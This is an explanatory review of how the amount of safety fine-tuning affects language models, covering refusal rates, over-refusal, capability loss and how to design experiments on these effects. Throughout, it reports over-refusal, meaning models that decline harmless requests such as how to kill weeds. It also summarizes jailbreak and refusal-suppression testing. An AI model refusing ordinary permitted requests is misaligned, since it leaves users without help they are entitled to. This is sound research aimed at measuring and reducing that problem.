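# Dose, intensity and stopping point in safety fine-tuning

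## What makes up the dose of safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a language model to reduce its harmful responses. A model trained only to follow instructions tends to follow harmful ones too, and may well write a guide to breaking into a house if asked. Safety fine-tuning adds examples of better responses, or rewards for them, so that the model learns to decline such requests. A well-known side effect is that a model that has learned to decline questions about killing people may also start to decline harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

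How far either change goes depends on the *dose*, or how much of this training the model gets. The dose consists of the number of safety examples in the data, their share of the data, the number of training steps, and how strongly the procedure keeps the model close to its starting point. Two teams that both report safety-tuning a model can differ nearly a hundredfold on some of these quantities.

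### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$, and adjusts the model's weights to make $y$ more probable. Training lowers the loss $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, a sum over the tokens (word fragments) of the response. Each adjustment uses a small batch of examples and counts as one step; one pass through all the data is an epoch. To build safety data for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from a collection that people had written to provoke harmful answers, then used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal.

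In preference training, an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the trainer fits a reward model to those choices, then updates the language model to maximize its average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, with the loss $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\big)$. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. In both methods, $\beta$ is the regularization strength.

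Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits which numbers training can change, and it works with either kind of training. The trainer freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices of rank $r$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r=4$, that leaves 32,768 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A low rank restricts what an update can do, so the rank is arguably part of the dose too.

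### What researchers measure

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. A simple way to count refusals is to look for stock phrases. For one of their test sets, Bianchi and colleagues counted responses that began with "No" or "I am sorry". According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), phrase matching undercounts refusals on fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style, so that study uses another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge. The undercounting is a particular problem for studies of dose. If longer training changes how a model phrases its refusals, the matcher's error changes with the dose, and the measured refusal rate can change only because the wording did.

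The unsafe-response rate is the share of responses to harmful prompts that a judge marks as harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) measures it with LlamaGuard-3, a classifier of unsafe content, and averages the results over three sets of harmful prompts (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak). It measures refusal with a different classifier, WildGuard. Subtracting one rate from 100% does not give the other, because a response can be neither a refusal nor unsafe by the judge's criteria. For example, LlamaGuard-3's elections category covers only false information about electoral systems, so the classifier may mark targeted political propaganda as safe. Harmfulness is also harder to judge than refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses three judges for harmfulness but only WildGuard for refusal, on the grounds that refusal is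 the more regular distinction.

Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request. The standard test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts of ten types, each resembling something dangerous ("kill a Python process"), and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits ("kill a person"), all written by hand. Without the counterparts, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score. Human annotators sorted each response into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model lectures first and then answers. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Without the system prompt, the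 same model fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%, so a comparison between doses needs the same system prompt throughout.

Two other sources of test prompts come up often. OR-Bench, as López-Ávila and colleagues describe it, extends the XSTest idea to a larger scale with automatically generated prompts that look toxic but are benign. The adversarial-benign part of WildJailbreak, which *Self-Mined Hardness* draws on, contains harmless requests written like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framings. Small differences between neighbouring doses can easily be noise, especially when the test set is small. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points on 50 prompts, compared with about 3 on the full 250.

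Capability loss means that a model performs worse on tasks unrelated to safety. Bianchi and colleagues checked for it with BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), PIQA (physical common sense), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and AlpacaEval, in which ChatGPT compares the model's responses with those of a reference model. Multiple-choice tests like the first three usually score whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. A model can pass them and still refuse a harmless question about weeds, so an unchanged score is no evidence against over-refusal.

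Measuring several outcomes at once matters because a large improvement on one can accompany a large decline on another. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, its unsafe-response rate on the three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. At the same checkpoint (the same saved copy of the weights), its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

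### The dose as a list of six numbers

The tuple $(n, m, s, \eta, \beta, \tau)$ describes the treatment. Here $n$ is the number of safety examples, $m$ the mix ratio (their share of all training examples), $s$ the number of training steps, $\eta$ the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), $\beta$ the regularization strength and $\tau$ the stopping rule, which determines the checkpoint the developer keeps. Although $\tau$ is a rule rather than a number, the tuple includes it because it can override $s$. For example, if a developer runs 600 steps but keeps the checkpoint from step 200, that model has had 200 steps of training.

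Filled in for one condition from each of two studies, the tuple looks like this.

| Component | Bianchi and colleagues, 500 safety examples | López-Ávila and colleagues, refusal data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 500 | about 40,200 |
| Mix ratio | 2.4% | 100% |
| Steps | roughly 630 at batch size 128 | about 5,000 per epoch at batch size 8, for up to 12 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001, with warm-up and decay |
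| Regularization | no penalty term | no penalty term; a KL term enters with benign data |
| Stopping rule | best validation loss, checked every 50 steps | a checkpoint every epoch; comparisons at epochs 1, 4 and 12 |

Over its twelve epochs, the López-Ávila model is trained on about 480,000 safety examples, counting repeats, compared with at most 2,000 for the Bianchi model. The López-Ávila model's learning rate is ten times smaller, which offsets part of that gap, but the table alone doesn't show how much.

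The components also depend on each other. With batch size $b$, $g$ general examples and $e$ epochs, the mix ratio is $m = n/(n+g)$ and the number of steps is $s = e(n+g)/b$. Adding safety examples to a fixed stock of general data raises both the mix ratio and the number of steps, while adding general data lowers the mix ratio and raises the number of steps. To vary one component and hold the rest fixed, an experimenter has to compensate, usually by adjusting $g$ or $e$. When a paper reports a change in "the amount of safety data", two or three components have often changed at once.

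### When "the effect of safety fine-tuning" names one thing

Statisticians who work on causal inference define an effect through potential outcomes. $Y(a)$ is the result a unit would show if someone set its treatment to $a$, and the effect is the difference between $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$. To connect this definition to data, they need the consistency assumption, which states that a unit that received treatment $a$ shows the outcome $Y(a)$.

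This assumption, which sounds like a tautology, can fail when the treatment has more than one version. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, use the example of testing whether a female icon beside a post on an online forum reduces the number of "likes" it gets. If red and blue female icons have different effects and nobody recorded the colour, $Y(1)$ has no single value. Randomly assigning icons to posts does not fix this, because the treatment itself is still poorly defined. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* gives a medical example that also applies to language models. When starting times, dosages and durations vary but all carry the label "treated", the contrast with "untreated" is no longer clearly defined. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* says that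 the analyst is then comparing different treatments under the same label.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele isolated the condition under which versions do no harm and called it treatment-variation irrelevance. In the notation of VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, $Y_j(a,k)$ is the outcome for unit $j$ under treatment $a$ in version $k$, and the condition is

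$$Y_j(a,k) = Y_j(a,k') \quad \text{for every unit } j, \text{ treatment } a \text{ and pair of versions } k, k'.$$

*Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) gives doses as an example of versions in its summary of this literature. Here, the unit is a starting model, the treatment is safety fine-tuning versus none, and the version is the tuple. The condition would then require 100 safety examples and 40,000 to leave the model with the same refusal rate, over-refusal and capabilities, which nobody believes. Consistency can still hold if the version is recorded, since the observed outcome then equals $Y_j(a,k)$ for the version actually given. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with hidden versions, such as the surgeon's skill in a study of surgery.

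VanderWeele and Hernan add that a version can be irrelevant for one outcome and relevant for another. In safety fine-tuning, this can depend on the content of the examples, which the tuple leaves out. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares refusal examples that consist only of a statement of refusal with examples that give only the reason for declining. With 512 examples of either kind, Llama-3.1-8B complied with almost none of the harmful prompts (0% on both test sets after the statements, 2% and 4% after the reasons). On XSTest's safe prompts, it complied with 32% after the statements and 75% after the reasons. The two versions are therefore nearly interchangeable for harmful prompts but not for safe ones. The tuple's six entries are a minimum, and reports should also state what the safety examples contain.

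It still seems reasonable to ask whether safety fine-tuning works, provided one specifies which version one means. Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about body weight. Hernán and Taubman held that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined, since the effect of losing weight may depend on whether one loses it by exercise or by liposuction. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that by this standard obesity could not count as a cause, and epidemiologists could study only interventions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2019) takes a middle position. In its example, "starting breastfeeding" covers anything from a few days to many months, so researchers should say more precisely which exposure they mean. The objection from obesity has little force for safety fine-tuning anyway. No one assigns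 people their weight, whereas a developer chooses every entry of the tuple and has it in a configuration file, so the version used is unknown to readers only if the paper omits it.

Another option is to average over the versions of a treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan show that when versions vary, an ordinary estimate is the average effect under whatever process assigned them, provided the usual assumptions about confounding hold. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, describes this as an imaginary trial that draws each participant's version at random from those in the data. The average is useful to a patient who cannot choose the surgeon, but much less useful to a developer, who can choose the dose. For the developer, an average over published recipes mostly reflects the habits of the people who published them.

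The alternative is to treat every version as a separate treatment, but VanderWeele and Hernan warn that this leaves little data on each one. For language models, each version requires at least one training run, and several to measure how much results vary by chance. López-Ávila and colleagues trained with a single random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run), while *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning* used five.

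### Three recipes with the same dose

The three invented recipes below show that "the same dose" can mean different things. Each uses a batch size of 128 and runs for four epochs. A safety exposure is one instance of the model training on a safety example, so an example seen in four epochs counts four times.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
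| General examples | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Mix ratio | 2.4% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training steps | about 641 | about 2,563 | about 16 |
| Safety exposures | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Safety examples per step, on average | 3 | 3 | 125 |

The table supports different comparisons of A, B and C, all correct, depending on how dose is measured. A and C have the same dose in safety examples, and B has four times as much. A and B are equal in mix ratio, and C is forty-one times stronger. All three differ in training steps, and C is the weakest by a factor of forty. A and C are equal again in safety exposures.

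The recipes may also affect the model differently. In A, each step averages the gradients from about 3 safety examples with those from 125 ordinary ones, which keep training the model to answer most requests. C has no ordinary examples, so it might over-refuse badly, but it also takes only 16 steps, which may hardly change the model at a low learning rate. Which effect is larger depends on the learning rate $\eta$. One could try to settle the matter by measuring the dose received, for instance as KL divergence from the starting model, instead of the dose given.

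The stopping rule separates the three recipes further. Suppose all three follow the rule from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which is to check the validation loss every 50 steps and keep the best checkpoint. Recipe B then has 51 checkpoints to choose from, A has 12, and C finishes before the first check. Bianchi and colleagues also drew their 500 validation examples at random from the training data, and at a mix ratio of 2.4% only about 12 of those would be safety examples. The rule therefore picks the checkpoint that is best at ordinary instructions, and the amount of safety training the model gets is close to accidental.

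Running Recipe B for one epoch instead of four gives a better comparison with A. B then takes about 641 steps, with a mix ratio of 2.4% and 2,000 safety exposures, and matches A on all three. The safety data differ only in that B shows 2,000 different examples once, while A shows 500 examples four times (the general data differ in the same way). Comparing the two therefore gives some evidence about the effect of example variety. Matching C to A is impractical, because C would need about 164 epochs to reach 641 steps, and a model that has seen the same 500 refusals 164 times may have memorized them. A comparison of two training methods at one such setting has all of these ambiguities.

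### Installing safety and protecting it

The same tuple can serve to install safe behaviour in a model that lacks it, or to protect safe behaviour that a model already has while it trains for something else. Bianchi and colleagues installed safe behaviour. When they read the first 50 responses to malicious instructions from their LLaMA model with no safety data, 44 were unsafe. Protection can be needed even when the new training data looks harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) substantially weakened the safety of two models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning* studies the same kind of erosion after a single epoch on 2,000 GSM8K problems.

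The distinction changes what a dose of zero means. With no safety examples, the curve in an installing study starts from an unsafe model, while in a protecting study it starts from a model that was safe and has lost some of its safety, by an amount that depends on how much other training it received. A statement such as "300 safety examples were enough" is therefore incomplete in a protecting study unless it is reported with the size of the task data, the number of steps spent on them and the learning rate.

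A larger regularization strength $\beta$ penalizes the model more for moving away from its starting point. This works against installing safety, because the starting model is unsafe, but it helps when the goal is to protect safety the model already has. A finding that a larger $\beta$ made models safer, or less safe, therefore has to be reversed before it is applied to the other kind of study. Some recipes install and protect safety at the same time. Qwen3-8B already refused 9.47% of the political requests that López-Ávila and colleagues wanted it to refuse. Their full method trains on refusals for harmful prompts without a penalty and uses a KL term to preserve the model's old behaviour on benign ones.

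## Experiments that vary the number of safety examples

The most direct way to measure the effect of dose is to train several copies of one model on increasing numbers of safety examples and test each copy. If the rest of the training stays fixed, the results form a dose-response curve. In most published curves, harmful responses become rarer as the number of examples grows, but the number needed varies widely. One study found most of the benefit within the first 1,000 examples, while in another the rate of harmful responses was still falling at 63,094. Much of this variation probably comes from other things that changed along with the number of examples.

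### An early curve, from 0 to 2,000 examples

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues took 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses, and added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety instructions. They used LoRA to train LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture for four epochs. None of the models had been trained on instructions before.

Bianchi and colleagues trained a small language model on conversations that people had rated from 0 to 4 for harmfulness, then used it to score responses to malicious, hateful and controversial instructions. The average harm score began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples were enough for most of the drop. The pattern was the same for all three fine-tuned models, and also when OpenAI's content moderation service did the scoring. However, the first scorer had been trained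 only on attempts to provoke harm, and it also rated helpful answers to ordinary instructions as harmful, so a model that simply refused more could have looked safer than it was. The researchers trained another version of the scorer with 2,000 ordinary helpful examples, which fixed this error, and harm scores still fell in the same pattern.

Capability hardly changed with the number of safety examples. Across the seven doses, LLaMA 7B scored 76.9–77.3% on BoolQ, 34.2–35.2% on OpenBookQA and 79.3–79.8% on PIQA, with no trend on any of them. This agreed with what Meta reported for Llama 2.

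Over-refusal did rise with the dose. At 2,000 examples, the model responded with exaggerated safety to more than half of the 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The exact figure is imprecise because there were so few prompts. They also covered only five types, with ten prompts each (one type is figurative language, such as "kill time"), so a model that refused every prompt of two types would score 40%. Still, the rate climbed over a series of doses, which is hard to attribute to chance. Bianchi and colleagues suspect the cause was a lack of safety training examples like the XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless.

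Harmfulness had mostly levelled off by 1,000 examples, while over-refusal was still increasing at 2,000. With this recipe, the second thousand examples made the model only slightly safer but much less helpful.

The choice of checkpoint complicates this slightly, because the stopping rule gave more weight to refusals at higher doses. With 100 safety examples in the mixture, only two or three of the 500 validation examples would be safety examples, compared with about 45 when the mixture has 2,000. Bianchi and colleagues tested no more than 2,000 safety examples. They wrote that they were certain more safety training would at some point compromise the model in other ways, and later studies found that point.

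### How many examples it takes to reduce harm

The later studies mostly start from models that already had safety training, and test them with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around that training. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and rewrote each one in about twenty jailbreak styles. For each model, they kept the requests it answered unsafely and made preference pairs, with the unsafe answer as the rejected response and a safe answer from an unrelated model as the preferred one. They then trained with DPO on growing numbers of these pairs.

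The tests used topics and jailbreak styles that were absent from training. Over the full training sets, unsafe-response rates fell by 10% to 30%, with most of the gain in the first 2,000 pairs. Qwen-2.5-7B instead improved at a roughly constant rate until the data ran out. Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the responses and agreed with human raters 78% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (75%). Neither rate is high, so small differences between doses deserve little trust.

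In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested a wider range of doses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on ten doses, from 100 to 63,094 preference pairs, taken from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts with two responses each. They also ran a second series on a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs in which one response is always safe and the other unsafe. The test combined harmful requests with a refusal-suppression attack, an instruction not to use the usual language of refusal. Before this training, 34.9% of the model's responses under the attack were unsafe.

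| Preference pairs | Unsafe-response rate, original data | Unsafe-response rate, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | |

With the original data, the first 200 pairs had no measurable effect. From 5,000 pairs on, each doubling lowered the rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points, with no sign of levelling off at the largest dose. With the filtered data, the rate reached almost zero with fewer than a tenth as many pairs.

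Guan and colleagues used three random seeds at 100 and 200 pairs, but only one at larger doses. The standard deviation between runs with different seeds averaged about half a point. This probably understates the noise at larger doses, because the runs at 100 and 200 pairs had barely changed the model and the average includes other methods as well as DPO. In a separate experiment with 787 to 1,500 pairs per run, the standard deviation for DPO averaged 1.8 points. The small drop between 2,000 and 5,000 original pairs could therefore be chance, but the overall fall from about 35% to 10% is too large to be chance.

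Why did 100 examples help in 2023 and do nothing here? The starting points differ, for one thing. The LLaMA model without safety data followed most malicious instructions, so even a weak lesson would show. The test differs too. When Guan and colleagues put harmful requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B directly, with no jailbreak, it complied with only 6.1% of them before the extra training, and with none after DPO on the 5,406 filtered pairs. On direct requests there was almost nothing left to improve. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had a similar problem with two of their four benchmarks, where the original models were already so safe that the patterns were mostly noise. An easy test makes any curve look saturated early. (A third reason, the number of training steps, comes up below.)

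The effect of adding safety data also depends on the kind of harmful prompt. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed increasing amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and divided harmful prompts into three kinds. *Explicit* prompts contain a dangerous fact or term, such as a slur or the name of a banned drug, but have no malicious intent. *Implicit* prompts have a malicious purpose but contain no such term. The third kind combines the two. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share of safe responses to implicit prompts rose quickly and then levelled off, while the share for explicit prompts kept rising up to the largest amount of safety data tested.

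They then varied the two kinds separately, fixing the number of implicit examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and raising the number of explicit examples from 0 to 100,000. Adding explicit examples at first improved responses to both kinds of prompt, but later improved only responses to explicit prompts. Raising the number of implicit examples above 3,000 made little difference.

Tan and colleagues explain this by what the model has to learn. A few thousand examples can teach the general habit of declining requests with a malicious purpose, but recognizing explicit harms takes separate knowledge for each case. For example, a model must learn that acetaminophen is a common painkiller while acetomorphine is heroin. Without that knowledge, it can't respond well to a prompt about acetomorphine, even if it has been trained to refuse harmful requests. In support, they report that no training method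 raised the share of safe responses to explicit prompts above 90%. When they let one trained model look up documents and check its own answers, the share rose from 72.9% to 90.1% with no further safety training. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking up documents and how much from checking answers.

### Over-refusal and capability at larger doses

Adding safety examples may continue to reduce harm long after it has begun to cause other problems, such as over-refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, using its full set of 80,000 prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000. Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate was steady at first, but it climbed steeply after 2,000 pairs and exceeded 20% on both sets near 4,000. The rates of the other three models stayed roughly stable up to about 6,500 pairs, the limit of the main experiment.

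That stability did not hold at all larger doses. In additional runs with 10,000 to 100,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the full set and 70% of the hard subset with 50,000 pairs. Qwen-2.5-72B did not change even at 100,000. The researchers had to add unlabelled requests from other datasets to reach these doses, and this change in the kind of data may partly explain the jump in Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. They also counted refusals by keyword, a method whose errors can vary with the dose.

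Guan and colleagues measured over-refusal in three models at 5,406 filtered pairs, but did not track it along their series. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 47.6% to 69.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 3.2% to 5.2% in Qwen2.5-14B, but fell from 10.8% to 8.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The same dose reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's unsafe-response rate to 0.3%, so the unsafe-response curve alone would make 5,406 pairs look like an excellent choice for that model, despite its high rate of over-refusal.

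Capability loss appears at even larger doses, and rather suddenly. Tan and colleagues averaged a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. For Llama3-8B, the average was 67.3% before training and 67.3% after DPO with 20,000 safety examples, then 59.8% with 60,000. For Qwen2-7B, the three figures were 79.5%, 79.3% and 71.0%. Both models lost about 8 points between 20,000 and 60,000 examples. A series that ended at 20,000 would have shown no loss, like the one that ended at 2,000. The main results don't include an over-refusal benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from refusing ordinary questions and how much from worse answers.

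Lower benchmark scores and more frequent refusals can occur separately. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-72B, trained on 100,000 pairs, lost around 10% of its score on a standard collection of benchmarks, but its refusal rate did not change. Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its score on those benchmarks, but its refusals multiplied and its free-text answers to knowledge questions matched the reference answers much less closely. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B's free-text scores showed the same drop, while its multiple-choice scores were unchanged. The free-text measure counts overlapping words, so a change in style also lowers the score.

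Later training can weaken both the wanted and unwanted effects of a dose. Guan and colleagues trained their DPO models further on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the unsafe-response rate went back up from 0.3% to 17.0% under refusal suppression and from 1.3% to 41.0% under a role-play jailbreak, while over-refusal fell from 69.2% to 32.4%. They ran this test only on models trained with 5,406 pairs, so it does not show whether the effects of a larger dose would have lasted longer.

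### Model family, model size and the content of the examples

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that a model's family affects its response to safety training more than its size does. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen-2.5-72B after only 1,000 pairs. Their strongest evidence is for the effect of family. When they trained the two large models with the same batch size and learning rate, Llama's over-refusal rose sharply while Qwen's did not.

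Their comparisons across model sizes are weaker because the training settings also changed with size. The small models used a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0000001, while the large ones used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate ten times higher. One pass through 2,000 pairs therefore took 250 steps for a small model and about 31 larger steps for a large one. Llama-3.1-70B started to over-refuse after far fewer pairs than Llama-3.1-8B, but the learning rate could explain part of the gap. Each model also trained on its own unsafe answers, of which between 2,153 and 6,410 were available. Models that were safer to begin with had fewer, so the largest possible dose depended on safety, which the study was measuring.

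The other studies provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns at 7 and 13 billion parameters, but they did not test whether a larger model needs more examples to reach a given level of safety. Guan and colleagues compared over-refusal in three models at one dose. The smallest model over-refused far more than the others, but it also had the highest over-refusal before training.

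The number of examples needed to reach a given unsafe-response rate can vary more than tenfold depending on their content. In the table above, 2,000 filtered pairs bring the rate to 12.8%, about the same as 40,000 pairs of original data (12.2%). At any given number of pairs, the two series use the same model, learning rate and number of steps, so they differ only in content. A likely reason for the gap is that many of the original pairs contain two safe responses or two unsafe ones, which give the model little information about when to decline. Guan and colleagues also found an advantage for filtered data in Llama-3.1-8B, where the unsafe-response rate was 0% after 5,406 filtered pairs and 12.5% after all 63,094 original pairs, with over-refusal near 9% in both cases.

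The grammar of the safety prompts also makes a difference. Bianchi and colleagues repeated their series with the prompts written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of instructions. Models trained on the questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the same number of prompts written as instructions. An equal mixture worked about as well as instructions alone. *Refuse without Refusal* showed, in its comparison for harmless prompts, that the wording of the responses matters too.

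Tan and colleagues argue from their curves that a small, well-chosen set can replace a large one. They selected 14,000 safety examples (10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed) and compared the result with ordinary DPO on 20,000 and 60,000 examples. The table below gives the figures for Llama3-8B, with the share of safe responses in the first three rows. BeaverTails is a public set of harmful prompts, WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Bal-Safe is a set of hard prompts from the researchers' own search app.

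| Test | Before training | DPO, 20,000 | DPO, 60,000 | Selected 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 95.4% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| WildChat | 80.6% | 90.3% | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| Bal-Safe | 53.8% | 70.9% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| Capability average | 67.3% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 67.9% |

The selected set avoids the capability loss and does far better on Bal-Safe. It does slightly worse than 60,000 examples on the two public test sets, so the claim that it outperforms the larger doses is only partly true. The table also can't be used to separate the effect of selection from the effects of using fewer examples and a different training method. The method used for the 14,000-example model scores segments of each response and ignores those that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In a separate comparison at 14,000 examples, Tan and colleagues found that this method was safer than ordinary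 DPO, so some of the advantage in the last column comes from the method.

### More examples usually means more training

All these studies share a confound. Adding safety examples without changing the rest of the training recipe also increases the number of training steps and, if the data include general examples, the proportion of safety examples.

Guan and colleagues note that because their training schedule was fixed, larger sets generally brought more optimization steps and more computation. They therefore describe their result as "practical scaling under fixed training recipes" and don't claim to have isolated the effect of the number of examples. With two epochs and a batch size of 256, 63,094 pairs take about 490 steps, while 100 pairs don't fill one batch, so the model gets two steps at most. Their curve may start flat because 100 pairs contain too little information, or only because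 two steps are too few to change a model. By comparison, the model in the 2023 experiment was trained for about 630 steps even at its lowest safety dose.

| Study | Safety examples | Safety share | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 | 0.5% to 9.1% | about 630 to 690 |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, main runs | up to about 6,500 | 100% | rise in proportion to the examples |
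| Tan and colleagues, DPO runs | 20,000 and 60,000 | 7% and 19% | rise by about 14% |
| Guan and colleagues | 100 to 63,094 | 100% | about 2 to 490 |

(The step counts for the second and third rows assume a fixed number of epochs.)

The table shows two kinds of experiment. In the DPO studies that used safety data alone, the share of safety data is constant and the number of training steps rises in proportion to the number of examples. In the studies that mixed in general data, the number of steps hardly changes and the share of safety data rises instead. Between the lowest and highest doses in the 2023 experiment, training got only 9% longer, but the average number of safety examples in a batch of 128 rose from less than one to almost twelve. That experiment therefore tests the mix ratio at least as much as the count, and experiments that vary the ratio directly are a better guide to its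 effect.

More steps cannot be the whole explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 42 steps on filtered pairs reduced unsafe responses far more than 490 steps on the original ones. On the other hand, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues give some reason to think that repetition and sheer training time do part of the work. They trained models on controlled subsets with one to six topics and one to twelve jailbreak styles. The amount of data affected safety more than its variety did. If new examples helped mainly through what was new in them, one would expect variety to matter more. (Two examples on the same topic can still differ, so this is only a hint.)

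Changing the number of safety examples can also change their quality. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model in rounds. In each round, a second model wrote new harmful prompts, and the LLaMA model trained on those of its own responses that passed thresholds for safety and helpfulness. To study the amount of safety data, they varied the safety threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 and the helpfulness threshold from 0 to 0.6. Lowering a threshold lets in more examples, but the added examples are of lower quality.

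Safety and helpfulness stayed fairly stable across the whole range, and neither rose steadily with the number of examples. The best thresholds were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, both short of the strictest setting. Quantity may still matter, because the harm from lower-quality data could have cancelled the benefit of having more of it. Ge and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between quantity and quality.

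Their successive rounds look like another dose-response curve. The unsafe-response rate on their own test set fell from 31.4% before the first round to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8% after the four rounds, with smaller gains each time. But each round started from the previous round's model and used prompts aimed at its remaining weaknesses, so the later examples differ from the earlier ones. The supply of examples also depended on the results, because successful attacks became scarce as the model became safer. The team stopped after the fourth round partly because it was getting hard to collect enough training data for another.

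### How to isolate the number of examples

Suppose a researcher fixes the mix ratio $m$, the batch size $b$ and the number of steps $s$. The number of safety exposures, counting repeats, is then

$$E = m \cdot b \cdot s,$$

which is fixed as well. The only thing left to vary is how many *different* examples make up those exposures. "More safety data, all else equal" can therefore only mean more variety. If the question is whether more exposures help, then either the share or the number of steps has to change, and the experiment should say which.

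One workable design trains for 640 steps on batches of 8 safety examples and 120 general ones, which gives 5,120 safety exposures at a share of 6.25%. The researcher trains one model on 160 different safety examples seen 32 times each, another on 640 seen 8 times, and a third on 2,560 seen twice. All three runs use the same 76,800 general examples, learning-rate schedule and rule for choosing a checkpoint (the simplest is to keep the last one). If the third model is safer than the first, variety helped. If all three are equally safe, 160 examples were enough, and any gains that earlier curves showed beyond that number had another cause. The first model may have memorized its 160 refusals, but that is a real consequence of having few examples and should count as part of the result.

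The researcher can also measure the effect of exposures by repeating the three runs at 320 and 1,280 steps, which gives nine recipes. Ordinary training can change refusal by itself, so each length also needs a run with no safety data, bringing the total to twelve recipes. With three seeds each, that makes 36 runs. Each seed should draw its own safety examples from one large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky selection. The smaller sets should be subsets of the larger ones.

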